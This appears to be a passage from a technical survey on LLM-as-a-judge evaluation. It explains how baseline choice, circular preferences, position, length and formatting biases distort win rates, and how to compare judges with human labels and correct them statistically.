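A fixed baseline keeps the number of comparisons manageable. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs, so comparing every pair on 750 prompts requires 173,250 verdicts, while comparing each model with one baseline requires fewer than 17,000. Using a baseline this way assumes that models can be ranked by how they do against a common opponent.

This can fail even with a perfect judge whose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In an invented example, a steady policy always writes answers that score 0, while half of an uneven policy's answers score 2 and the other half score −3.

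| | Win rate against a weak baseline (score −3) | Win rate against a strong baseline (score 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady policy | 95% | 5% |
| Uneven policy | 75% | 14% |

Win rate against a weak baseline favors models that are consistently decent, because nearly any decent answer wins. A strong baseline favors models that occasionally give excellent answers, since only an unusually good answer has much chance of beating it. The two baselines can therefore rank the same models differently. Both rankings are valid, but readers can't see the difference if a paper reports only one.

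Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of baseline affects the ranking of models. They took 22 models with existing answers to the 750 prompts of the newer Arena-Hard and had five openly available judges compare every pair, producing 866,250 verdicts. For each judge, they built one ranking from all the pairs. They then used each of the 22 models in turn as the only baseline and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the full one.

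Very strong and very weak baselines gave the worst rankings. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model from Google. The ranking it produced ordered only 5 of the 231 model pairs differently from the full ranking. The worst baseline was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with 21 pairs ordered differently. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model in this group, had 20. The pattern also appeared with the other judges, on AlpacaEval, and when the researchers used Chatbot Arena's human votes as the standard. Changing the baseline affected agreement with the human ranking at least as much as changing the judge did.

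Comparisons with a baseline give little information about how models rank when one side nearly always wins. As the baseline, o3 beat all 21 other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts don't help rank the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the two models get different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45 per cent of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline, compared with 61 per cent for the smaller o3 Mini, the highest figure for any baseline.

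These shares determine how many prompts an evaluation needs. The researchers considered two models whose verdicts differ on some prompts, with the better model ahead on 55 per cent of those and behind on 45. They wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The standard formula gives:

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 617

The figure 617 counts only informative prompts. The evaluation needs 1,012 prompts in total with the best baseline (617 / 0.61) and 1,372 with o3 (617 / 0.45), more than either Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval contains. If the better model is ahead on 60 per cent of the informative prompts, between 251 and 341 prompts in total are enough.

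With 61 per cent of prompts informative, the 55 to 45 split amounts to a difference of at most 6 points in win rate, not 10. That is larger than many of the gaps between training methods. The one-sided test also assumes that the evaluator knows in advance which model should be better. A two-sided test would need about 780 informative prompts. In a simulation with 54 per cent of prompts informative, the average for the 22 baselines, using the size of each win as well as its direction cut the number of prompts needed from 1,143 to 930.

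TL;DR has a similar problem, because its fixed human baseline becomes less useful for telling policies apart as they improve. The posters' own summaries were a demanding baseline in 2020, but later policies beat them in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons. If two policies each win 80 per cent of the time and their verdicts are independent, the verdicts differ on only 32 per cent of posts, compared with half if each policy wins 50 per cent of the time. Beating the baseline still shows that a policy has passed the level of the original writers.

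Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an outside baseline when it is unnecessary. A new training method usually has an obvious point of comparison, such as ordinary DPO, and the judge can compare the two directly. With three models, comparing every pair takes three verdicts per prompt, the same number as comparing each model with an outside baseline. An outside baseline makes sense for ranking many models, and one of middling strength works best. What counts as middling depends on the models being ranked, so a set of very strong models needs a stronger baseline. A trial on ten prompts with at least three models was enough to identify the least informative baselines. The study is limited because none of its judges was a GPT-4 model and its main standard was the judges' own full ranking, but the cause it identified would affect any judge.

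### Circular verdicts

Ranking models through a common baseline also relies on the judge being consistent across pairs. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. The Bradley-Terry model predicts how often A should beat C by multiplying the odds. If A beats B with probability 0.6 (odds of 1.5 to 1) and B beats C with probability 0.7 (odds of 2.33 to 1), the odds that A beats C are 1.5 × 2.33, or 3.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.78.

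Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested both kinds of consistency on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on three models' answers contradicted each other (for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) for about 4 per cent of instructions when the models clearly differed in quality, and for 8.5 per cent when all three were about equally good. Verdicts from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo were contradictory for 21 to 23 per cent of instructions, whether or not the models were close in quality.

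Most of this averaged out over the 805 instructions. The researchers found no outright circles in the win rates among 20 models, as long as the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. The sizes of the wins fitted the Bradley-Terry prediction less well. GPT-4 Turbo won 50 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 per cent. That 4-point gap could be partly chance, but the effect on rankings was considerable. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only a fifth of the models kept the same rank throughout. Some of that movement probably comes from sampling error and differences in how consistently the models perform, rather than from circularity.

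Position effects cause part of the inconsistency. Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4 Turbo's circular verdicts by 17 to 44 per cent compared with random order. Some circular verdicts remained on instructions where order made no difference, perhaps because the judge compares different pairs on different qualities. It might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for detail and C over A for style. Two common features of judge prompts, allowing ties and asking for step-by-step reasoning, increased the circular verdicts. Allowing ties also increased the position effects, while step-by-step reasoning reduced them.

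Stronger judges have not removed the problem. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that with Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 68 per cent of answers belonged to a group with inconsistent preferences. This figure is not comparable with the 4 to 8.5 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo, because it counts answers instead of sets of three, and a single circle of preferences can include many answers to the same question. It also includes cases in which the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. A judge can do this without contradiction if the differences between A and B and between B and C are too small to notice but the difference between A and C is large enough.

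Xu, Ruis and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament as a remedy. Every model is compared with every other, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the results gives each one a single score. These scores can't represent a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but comparing each model with many opponents spreads the circle's effect, so no single baseline determines the ranking. With length control in both cases, replacing the single baseline with a tournament raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent, and Kendall's correlation, a stricter measure, from 82.1 to 86.3 per cent. The gains are modest, and the tournament needs ten times as many comparisons, since 20 models form 190 pairs instead of 19.

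A shorter version of the tournament works like a binary search. The program first compares a new model with one from the middle of the ranking, then updates the new model's score and picks the next opponent from near that score. Placing a model on a leaderboard of 20 takes about five opponents, and the resulting rankings matched human votes almost as well as those from the full tournament.

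## How often the judge agrees with people

"Agreement with people" can mean how often the judge picks the same answer in a pair as a person does, how close its win rate is to the one human raters would give, or whether it ranks the models in the same order. A judge's ranking of models can match human votes well even if the judge and a person often choose different answers.

### Pairs, win rates and rankings

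Suppose people prefer a policy's answer to a baseline's on 80 per cent of prompts, and a judge agrees with them 60 per cent of the time, whichever answer they prefer. The judge then gives the policy a win rate of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56 per cent.

| Policy | Win rate from people | Win rate from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 56% |
| B | 60% | 52% |
| C | 40% | 48% |
| D | 20% | 44% |

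The judge ranks the policies in the correct order, although it does only slightly better than chance on single pairs. Its errors move all the win rates towards 50 per cent, making them wrong by up to 24 percentage points. The gap in win rate between neighbouring policies shrinks from 20 points to 4, so an evaluator needs at least 25 times as many prompts to detect it.

A better judge can still rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose people prefer policy X to the baseline on 55 per cent of prompts and policy Y on 50 per cent, and the judge agrees with them on 90 per cent of pairs for both policies. If all its errors for X go against X, X's win rate falls to 45 per cent. If its errors for Y cancel out, Y stays at 50 per cent and the judge ranks Y first. The win rate depends on whether the errors cancel, which the agreement figure does not measure.

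### The human study in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of 25 volunteers, who were students, recent graduates or visitors at Stanford, mainly in computer science. Each volunteer compared 25 pairs of TL;DR summaries and chose the one that better covered the post's most important points. One summary in each pair came from PPO at a temperature of 0. The other came from DPO, the supervised model or PPO at a temperature of 1. The researchers chose these three to cover a range of quality. Two people judged each pair for DPO and for high-temperature PPO, and one person judged each pair for the supervised model. The analysis leaves out the responses in which a volunteer could not choose, about 1 per cent of the total.

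| | DPO | Supervised model | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responses | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate from people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate from GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate from GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 agrees with people, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 agrees with people, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| People agree with each other | 65% | – | 87% |

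GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and it ranked the three systems in the same order as people did. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that it was a reasonable substitute for human raters. However, it gave the supervised model a win rate 11 points lower than people did with the concise prompt and 16 points lower with the simple one.

The direction of the disagreements explains this error. GPT-4 with the concise prompt disagreed with people on 21 per cent of the supervised model's pairs. If the win rates and agreement figures cover the same pairs, people must have preferred the supervised summary on 16 per cent of pairs and GPT-4 on the other 5 per cent, because the two win rates differ by 11 points. In 122 responses, that is about 20 disagreements one way and 6 the other, which is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4 disagreed with people more often on DPO's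 pairs, at 33 per cent, but the same calculation splits those disagreements 18.5 to 14.5. Most of them cancelled, so its win rate for DPO was off by only 4 points.

The high agreement on high-temperature PPO is less impressive than it looks, because people preferred the other summary, from PPO at temperature zero, 83 per cent of the time. A program that always chose the temperature-zero summary would therefore have agreed with them on 83 per cent of pairs. By the same arithmetic as before, GPT-4 agreed with people less than half the time when they preferred the high-temperature summary.

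### General questions and expert ones

The figure of more than 80 per cent from Zheng and colleagues comes from a larger study in which six models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions and 58 labelers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with people 85 per cent of the time, and people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. These figures count only cases where both sides picked a winner. With ties included, agreement was 66 per cent between GPT-4 and people and 63 per cent between people, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Leaving out ties removed more than a third of the votes used to compare GPT-4 with people.

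Leaving out ties also makes inconsistent judges look better, because Zheng and colleagues count a verdict as a tie if it changes when the two answers swap places. On a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people 87 per cent of the time without ties, and GPT-3.5 agreed 83 per cent of the time. With ties included, the figures were 64 and 54 per cent.

Agreement depends even more on which models are compared. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, to GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70 per cent of the time on the most closely matched models and nearly 100 per cent of the time on those furthest apart. A developer comparing two versions of one policy should expect agreement near 70 per cent.

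When GPT-4 and a person disagree, the person may sometimes be wrong. When labelers saw GPT-4's reasoning for a verdict they had disagreed with, they called it reasonable 75 per cent of the time and were willing to change their choice 34 per cent of the time. But a well-written explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong, so these figures do not measure how often GPT-4 was right.

The judge agreed with people less often on questions that need professional knowledge. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each group judged answers to 25 questions in its own field.

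| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agrees with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Experts agree with each other | 75% | 72% |

The experts objected to harmful or inaccurate advice that GPT-4 often missed. The study had only 25 questions per field, so the 4-point gain from asking GPT-4 to act as an expert could come from a single question. The gap between GPT-4 and the experts appeared in both fields, but the margin of error on each GPT-4 figure is nearly 20 points.

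### Agreement beyond chance

A raw percentage can mislead because two raters agree on some pairs by luck, and on more of them if one side usually wins. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the DPO study, people chose high-temperature PPO in 17 per cent of pairs, and GPT-4 with the concise prompt chose it in 12 per cent. If their choices were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.17 × 0.12 + 0.83 × 0.88, or 75 per cent of pairs. They actually agreed on 85 per cent, which gives a kappa of 0.40. For DPO, chance agreement is 51 per cent, so agreement of 67 per cent gives a kappa of 0.33. The two kappas are close, although the raw percentages are 18 points apart.

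Closely matched models lower kappa even for an ideal judge. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one answer in every pair, and the two models wrote the preferred answer equally often. A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 60 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.2. Two random people agree only 52 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.04. If 90 per cent of people preferred the same answer in every pair, kappa would be 0.8 for the judge and a random person, and 0.64 for two random people.

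This makes recent models a hard test. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for running judges, compared judges with human votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The comparison used English prompts and the 20 models with the most votes in a recent release of the data. Each kappa in the table has a margin of error of about 0.03.

| Judge | Kappa | Rank correlation with people | 95% interval for the rank correlation |
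|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.37 to 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.29 to 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.47 to 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.41 to 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.39 to 0.91 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.03 to 0.80 |

If people and the judge each choose either side about half the time, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on about 58 per cent of pairs. The rank correlations are much higher because averaging over many pairs cancels some of the errors, as in the example with four policies. They are still lower than in earlier studies, which included models of more varied quality. The intervals are too wide to show which judge gives the best ranking. Kappa separates the judges better, and it rises with size among the Qwen models.

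Lushtaku and colleagues also judged 200 of the prompts themselves, in French and English, and their choices matched the original votes with a kappa of only about 0.2. Every kappa they report for the judges in English is lower than this, although they write that the judges outperform it. The gap between 0.2 and 0.17 could be chance. Some of the disagreement may arise because LMArena's users vote on answers to their own questions, and nobody else knows exactly what they wanted.

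Judges, like reward models, can agree with people more than people agree with each other. If people split the same way on every pair, a judge could score at most about 0.45, by always choosing the majority's answer. This maximum would be lower if the split varied between pairs. The judges in the study were fairly inexpensive, at $0.25 to $4.16 per thousand verdicts, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

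To see how such errors affect the final scores, Lushtaku and colleagues replaced the human voters in 2,000 comparisons with a judge based on Gemma 4 31B and recalculated each model's Elo rating. The new ratings differed from the human ones by 54 points on average. A 54-point difference between two models corresponds to a 58 per cent win rate, so an error of that size could make two equal models look clearly different. Agreement also varied by language, and for three languages the judges might have done no better than chance.

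### Correcting the win rate

If people label some of the pairs, an evaluator can measure the judge's errors and correct the win rate for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses three measurements:

- p is the policy's win rate according to the judge.
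- q1 is how often the judge picks the policy's answer when people prefer that answer.
- q0 is how often the judge picks the baseline's answer when people prefer that one.

If θ is the win rate people would give, the judge's wins include the policy's real wins that it recognises and the baseline's wins that it gets wrong:

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

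Suppose the judge reports a win rate of 54 per cent and agrees with people 70 per cent of the time, whichever side they prefer. The corrected win rate is (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.4, or 60 per cent. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The formula assumes that every verdict is a win or a loss, so ties need a longer version with more error rates to estimate.

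Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes for six older models in Chatbot Arena, using 10 per cent of the votes to measure the judge's errors. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correction removed most of the error in all six win rates, but gave them a wide margin of error, between 9 and 13 points either way.

It did not always improve the ranking. The table shows how often the six models had exactly the same ranking as in the human votes across 100 random splits of the data.

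| Judge | Share of votes used to measure errors | Correct order, raw | Correct order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already good, and with few labels the correction added more noise than it removed.

This noise can make the judge worse than useless. The error in the corrected win rate has the variance:

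[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here n is the number of prompts the judge evaluates, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of labelled pairs in which people preferred the policy and the baseline. With 100 labels of each kind and unlimited prompts, the illustrative result of 60 per cent has a margin of error of 16 points. If the evaluator calculated the win rate directly from 200 human labels, without the judge, the margin would be 7 points.

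By this formula, the judge has to agree with people more than about 85 per cent of the time, whichever side they prefer, before the correction beats human labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test for the judge, GPT-4.1 mini passed the threshold when used to measure GPT-4's win rate.

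### Error rates that differ between policies

Labels are expensive, so an evaluator might measure q0 and q1 on one policy's answers and reuse them for another's. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the second policy has a different win rate, provided that q0 and q1 stay the same. The DPO study suggests that they can change a great deal. With the concise prompt, GPT-4's q1 and q0 work out at about 0.68 and 0.65 for DPO, and 0.63 and 0.91 for the supervised model. GPT-4 gave the supervised model a win rate of 32 per cent, and people gave it 43 per cent. Correcting GPT-4's figure with the q0 and q1 measured on DPO's answers gives a result below zero.

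Using the same error rates for two policies also cannot correct a wrong ranking, because the formula divides the gap between their raw win rates by J. Suppose human judgments give policy X a win rate of 60 per cent and policy Y a win rate of 57 per cent. The judge's q0 is 0.7 for both, but its q1 is 0.7 for X and 0.8 for Y.

| | X | Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate from people | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
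| Raw win rate from the judge | 54% | 58.5% | −4.5 points |
| Corrected with X's error rates | 60% | 71% | −11 points |

The judge has already reversed the order, and the correction makes the false lead more than twice as large.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem with real data. Judges marked single answers to exam questions as right or wrong, which involves the same formula. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma came out 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates widened this to 33.0 points. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the correction widened the deficit from 11.5 to 21.8 points. The confidence intervals for all four results excluded zero, so each would have looked like firm evidence that Qwen was more accurate.

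Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. It was this wide because the judge did poorly on Gemma's biology answers, where its J was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check can still miss a problem, as it did in mathematics, where the two models were almost equal. It found no clear difference in J, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind Qwen, again with intervals that excluded zero.

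### How many labels to collect

A method called PPI++ (short for prediction-powered inference) uses the labels more efficiently. It starts from the human win rate on the labelled pairs and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in which pairs people happened to label:

estimate = human win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on all pairs − judge's win rate on labelled pairs)

The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts track people's. For the illustrative judge, the best value is about 0.39. Suppose people give the policy a win rate of 58 per cent on the labelled pairs, while the judge gives it 52 per cent on those pairs and 54 per cent on all pairs. The estimate is then 58 + 0.39 × (54 − 52), or about 58.8 per cent. A poor judge gets a weight near zero, so the estimate stays close to the human win rate. In Fiedler's tests this method was the most reliable, although in biology it overstated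 Gemma's lead.

The next table gives the approximate number of human labels needed for a margin of error of 5 points when the true win rate is 60 per cent. The estimates apply when the judge evaluates a very large number of prompts and is equally accurate on both sides. Without a judge, the evaluator would need about 370 labels.

| How often the judge picks people's choice | Labels with the correction formula | Labels with PPI++ |
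|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2,100 | 310 |
| 80% | 710 | 240 |
| 90% | 225 | 135 |

A judge that agrees with people about 70 per cent of the time therefore saves only about a sixth of the labels, even with the better method. With the few hundred prompts of an ordinary benchmark, the savings would be even smaller.

About 200 labels are enough to check a judge for large errors. GPT-4 disagreed with people on 21 per cent of pairs for the supervised model. At that rate, 200 labelled pairs give the difference between the judge's win rate and the human one with a margin of about 6 points, which is small enough to detect an error of 11 points. About 400 labels per policy give a human win rate with a margin of 5 points, whatever the judge's quality. If two policies are nearly equal, people should compare their answers directly, although detecting a preference of 55 to 45 still takes about 780 comparisons,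 the same as with a model as the judge.

The labelled pairs should be a random sample of the evaluation pairs, because PPI++ gives wrong estimates if the labelled pairs' mix of wins and losses differs from the rest. Having two people label some of the same pairs shows how much they disagree. Fiedler advises reporting whether a win rate is raw or corrected, how many labels the correction used, whether the policies shared those labels, and the judge's error rates with confidence intervals.

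## What sways the judge besides quality

Comparing a judge's win rate with human labels can show the total error, but not its causes. Known causes include the order of the answers, their length and formatting, and which model wrote them. A bias distorts the win rate most when training changes the feature the judge favors. If a policy learns to write longer answers and the judge favors long answers, the win rate rises even if quality does not improve.

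### Answer order

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of answer order by having GPT-3.5 answer each opening MT-Bench question twice, so that neither answer had a systematic advantage. Each judge then compared the two answers in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured whichever came first | Favoured whichever came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
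| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

This test is hard because even people could not always tell the two answers apart. Part of Claude's bias was towards the name "Assistant A" rather than the first position. When the researchers renamed the assistants, its verdicts matched across both answer orders in 56.2 per cent of cases. Adding three examples of good judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5 per cent, but made each verdict four times as expensive. Greater consistency also does not guarantee that the verdicts are correct.

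Newer judges have the same problem on close comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 models judge every pair in both orders. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which is closer to comparing two versions of one policy. The table gives the share of pairs on which the two verdicts differed.

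| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| People (sample of questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

These mismatches have causes other than order. A model's verdicts vary at random from one run to the next. Different people judged the two orders, so the human figures include ordinary disagreement. Feng and colleagues attribute some of the models' inconsistency to criteria that shift from pair to pair. When a judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to every pair, mismatches fell by 16 per cent.

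The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a mismatch as a tie. This removes the advantage of position but shrinks real differences. Suppose a policy's answers are better than the baseline's on 60 per cent of prompts, and 44 per cent of all pairs become ties. If the judge is right about the rest and ties count as half a win, the measured win rate is 0.56 × 60 + 0.44 × 50, or 55.6 per cent.

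The extra ties also create contradictions. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, applied this rule with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and found inconsistent preferences in 15.2 per cent of the small groups of answers they checked. In most of these, the judge tied A with B and B with C but not A with C. One of their alternatives adds up the probabilities that the judge gives each verdict in the two orders:

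| | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B shown first | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In this invented example, the usual rule gives a tie because the two verdicts conflict, but A wins when the probabilities are added. Wang and colleagues' methods reduced the inconsistent groups to 4.4 per cent. Evaluators can add the probabilities only if they can read them from the judge, and doing so cancels the effect of order only if the bias is about equally strong in both directions.

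### Length

To test whether judges reward padding, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword the items without adding information, then put the reworded list above the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in only two. Plain repetition therefore rarely swayed GPT-4, but padding is usually less obvious.

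*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* reports a much larger effect from asking for longer or shorter answers. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers are the AlpacaEval baseline, so its standard win rate is 50 per cent by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9 per cent when researchers told it to be as concise as possible, and rose to 64.3 per cent when they asked for as much detail as possible. The benchmark is a poor measure of the model itself because changing only the instructions can move the score by 41 points.

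The length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if the policy's answers were as long as the baseline's. It uses logistic regression, a method that predicts a probability from a sum of terms:

P(policy wins) = sigmoid(model term + length term + prompt term)

The model term is a single number for how good the policy is compared with the baseline. The prompt term allows for the fact that some prompts are harder than others, and that policies differ in how much this affects them. The length term is:

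length term = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

Here φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this policy. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less and less. The length term is 0.76 × φ for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 × φ for an answer two standard deviations longer, and it never exceeds φ.

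The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each of the 805 prompts from the verdicts on all the models on the leaderboard.
2. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit the policy's own numbers, including φ, to its 805 verdicts.
3. Set the length term to zero and predict the policy's chance of winning on each prompt.
4. Average the 805 predictions.

Suppose on one prompt the model term is −0.3, the prompt term is 0.1 and φ is 0.5, and the policy's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.38, the three terms sum to 0.18, and the predicted chance of winning is 54.5 per cent. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2 and the chance is 45.0 per cent, so the policy is ahead on this prompt only because its answer is longer.

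The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50 per cent against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 40 per cent into 60. A simpler correction, such as dividing the win rate by the answer's length, would usually lose these properties.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent under the same instructions. The benchmark's rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase may be partly due to chance (p = 0.07). An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers climbed 20 places on the leaderboard, and open models trained with RLHF fell the most. This fits the suspicion that some developers had tuned their models to the benchmark's bias toward long answers.

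The length correction can be exploited. On one set of doctored answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7 per cent and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9 per cent. A mild penalty on large values of φ lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2 per cent and hardly changed the results for ordinary models.

### When longer answers say more

A more basic objection is that a longer answer may win because it contains more useful content, which the regression cannot distinguish from padding. It estimates φ from the judge's verdicts on the policy's own answers. If the policy writes more on prompts where it has more to offer, the length term includes part of that merit, and removing the term removes that part from the score.

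*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides an answer's quality into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict from the prompt.

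The researchers tested the division by changing one part at a time. Pasting GPT-4's answer three times in a row made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50 per cent. Biased, illogical or toxic answers with about the same information as the originals also lost most comparisons. Information and win rate both rose when the researchers asked for detailed answers and fell when they asked for concise ones. In these tests, length helped when it added information.

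Hu and colleagues wrote a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers, which raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50.0 to 70.2 per cent without any training. The average gain over six sets of prompts was 16.5 points for GPT-4 and 23.4 for GPT-3.5. Many published training methods gain less than this, so a rise of that size does not show that a policy has learned anything beyond answering as if someone had asked for more detail.

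Users might still prefer those fuller answers, but the experiment does not show whether they do, because GPT-4 was both the judge and the model tested. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of useful content, since an irrelevant fact can be as hard to predict as a relevant one.

To reduce the effect of length, AdapAlpaca keeps several baseline answers of different lengths for each prompt and compares the policy's answer with one of similar length. On this test, DPO still improved the win rates of Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but by less than on ordinary AlpacaEval, so part of its apparent gain came from longer answers.

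Length-matched baselines and the regression both measure quality at a given length. Neither shows whether the policy's answers are a suitable length, which matters a lot in a task such as TL;DR. A result is easier to interpret if the evaluator reports the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average length of the answers.

### Lists, bold text and links

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because it can often be removed without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers that contained a particular feature, made a copy of each without it, and used judges and reward models to compare the two versions, with 200 pairs for each feature. The table shows the formatted version's win rate, with ties counted as half a win, under GPT-4 Turbo and under FsfairX, a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters.

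| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 75.8% | 68.5% |
| Links | 87.3% | 64.5% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 15.0% |

If formatting had no value, an unbiased judge would choose the formatted answer close to 50 per cent of the time. The right figure may be somewhat higher, since a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow and a link can point to a source. These benefits alone still make GPT-4 Turbo's preference hard to justify, and in some cases it chose an answer with worse content because it used bold text.

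People share some of these tastes, though apparently less strongly. In votes from Chatbot Arena, bold text appeared in 7.6 per cent of preferred answers and 4.5 per cent of rejected ones. For lists the figures were 38.8 and 31.7 per cent, and for links there was almost no difference. In GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, bold text appeared in 42.8 per cent of preferred answers and 16.8 per cent of rejected ones. These counts do not control for content, and GPT-4's own answers make up half of the AlpacaEval data, so the baseline's formatting may explain some of the larger gap in GPT-4's verdicts.

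A few biased preference pairs are enough to give a reward model the same bias. Zhang and colleagues removed all answers with bold text or lists from their data, then added pairs in which the formatted answer always won, amounting to 0.7 per cent of the data. The reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5 to 88.0 per cent, and its preference for lists from 51.0 to 77.5 per cent.

With the same biased reward model, the two online methods, PPO and online DPO, both produced more bold text and lists than offline DPO. After one round on 20,000 prompts, online DPO already used about as much of this formatting as offline DPO did after training on 60,000. A judge that also favors this formatting would therefore exaggerate the advantage of online training.

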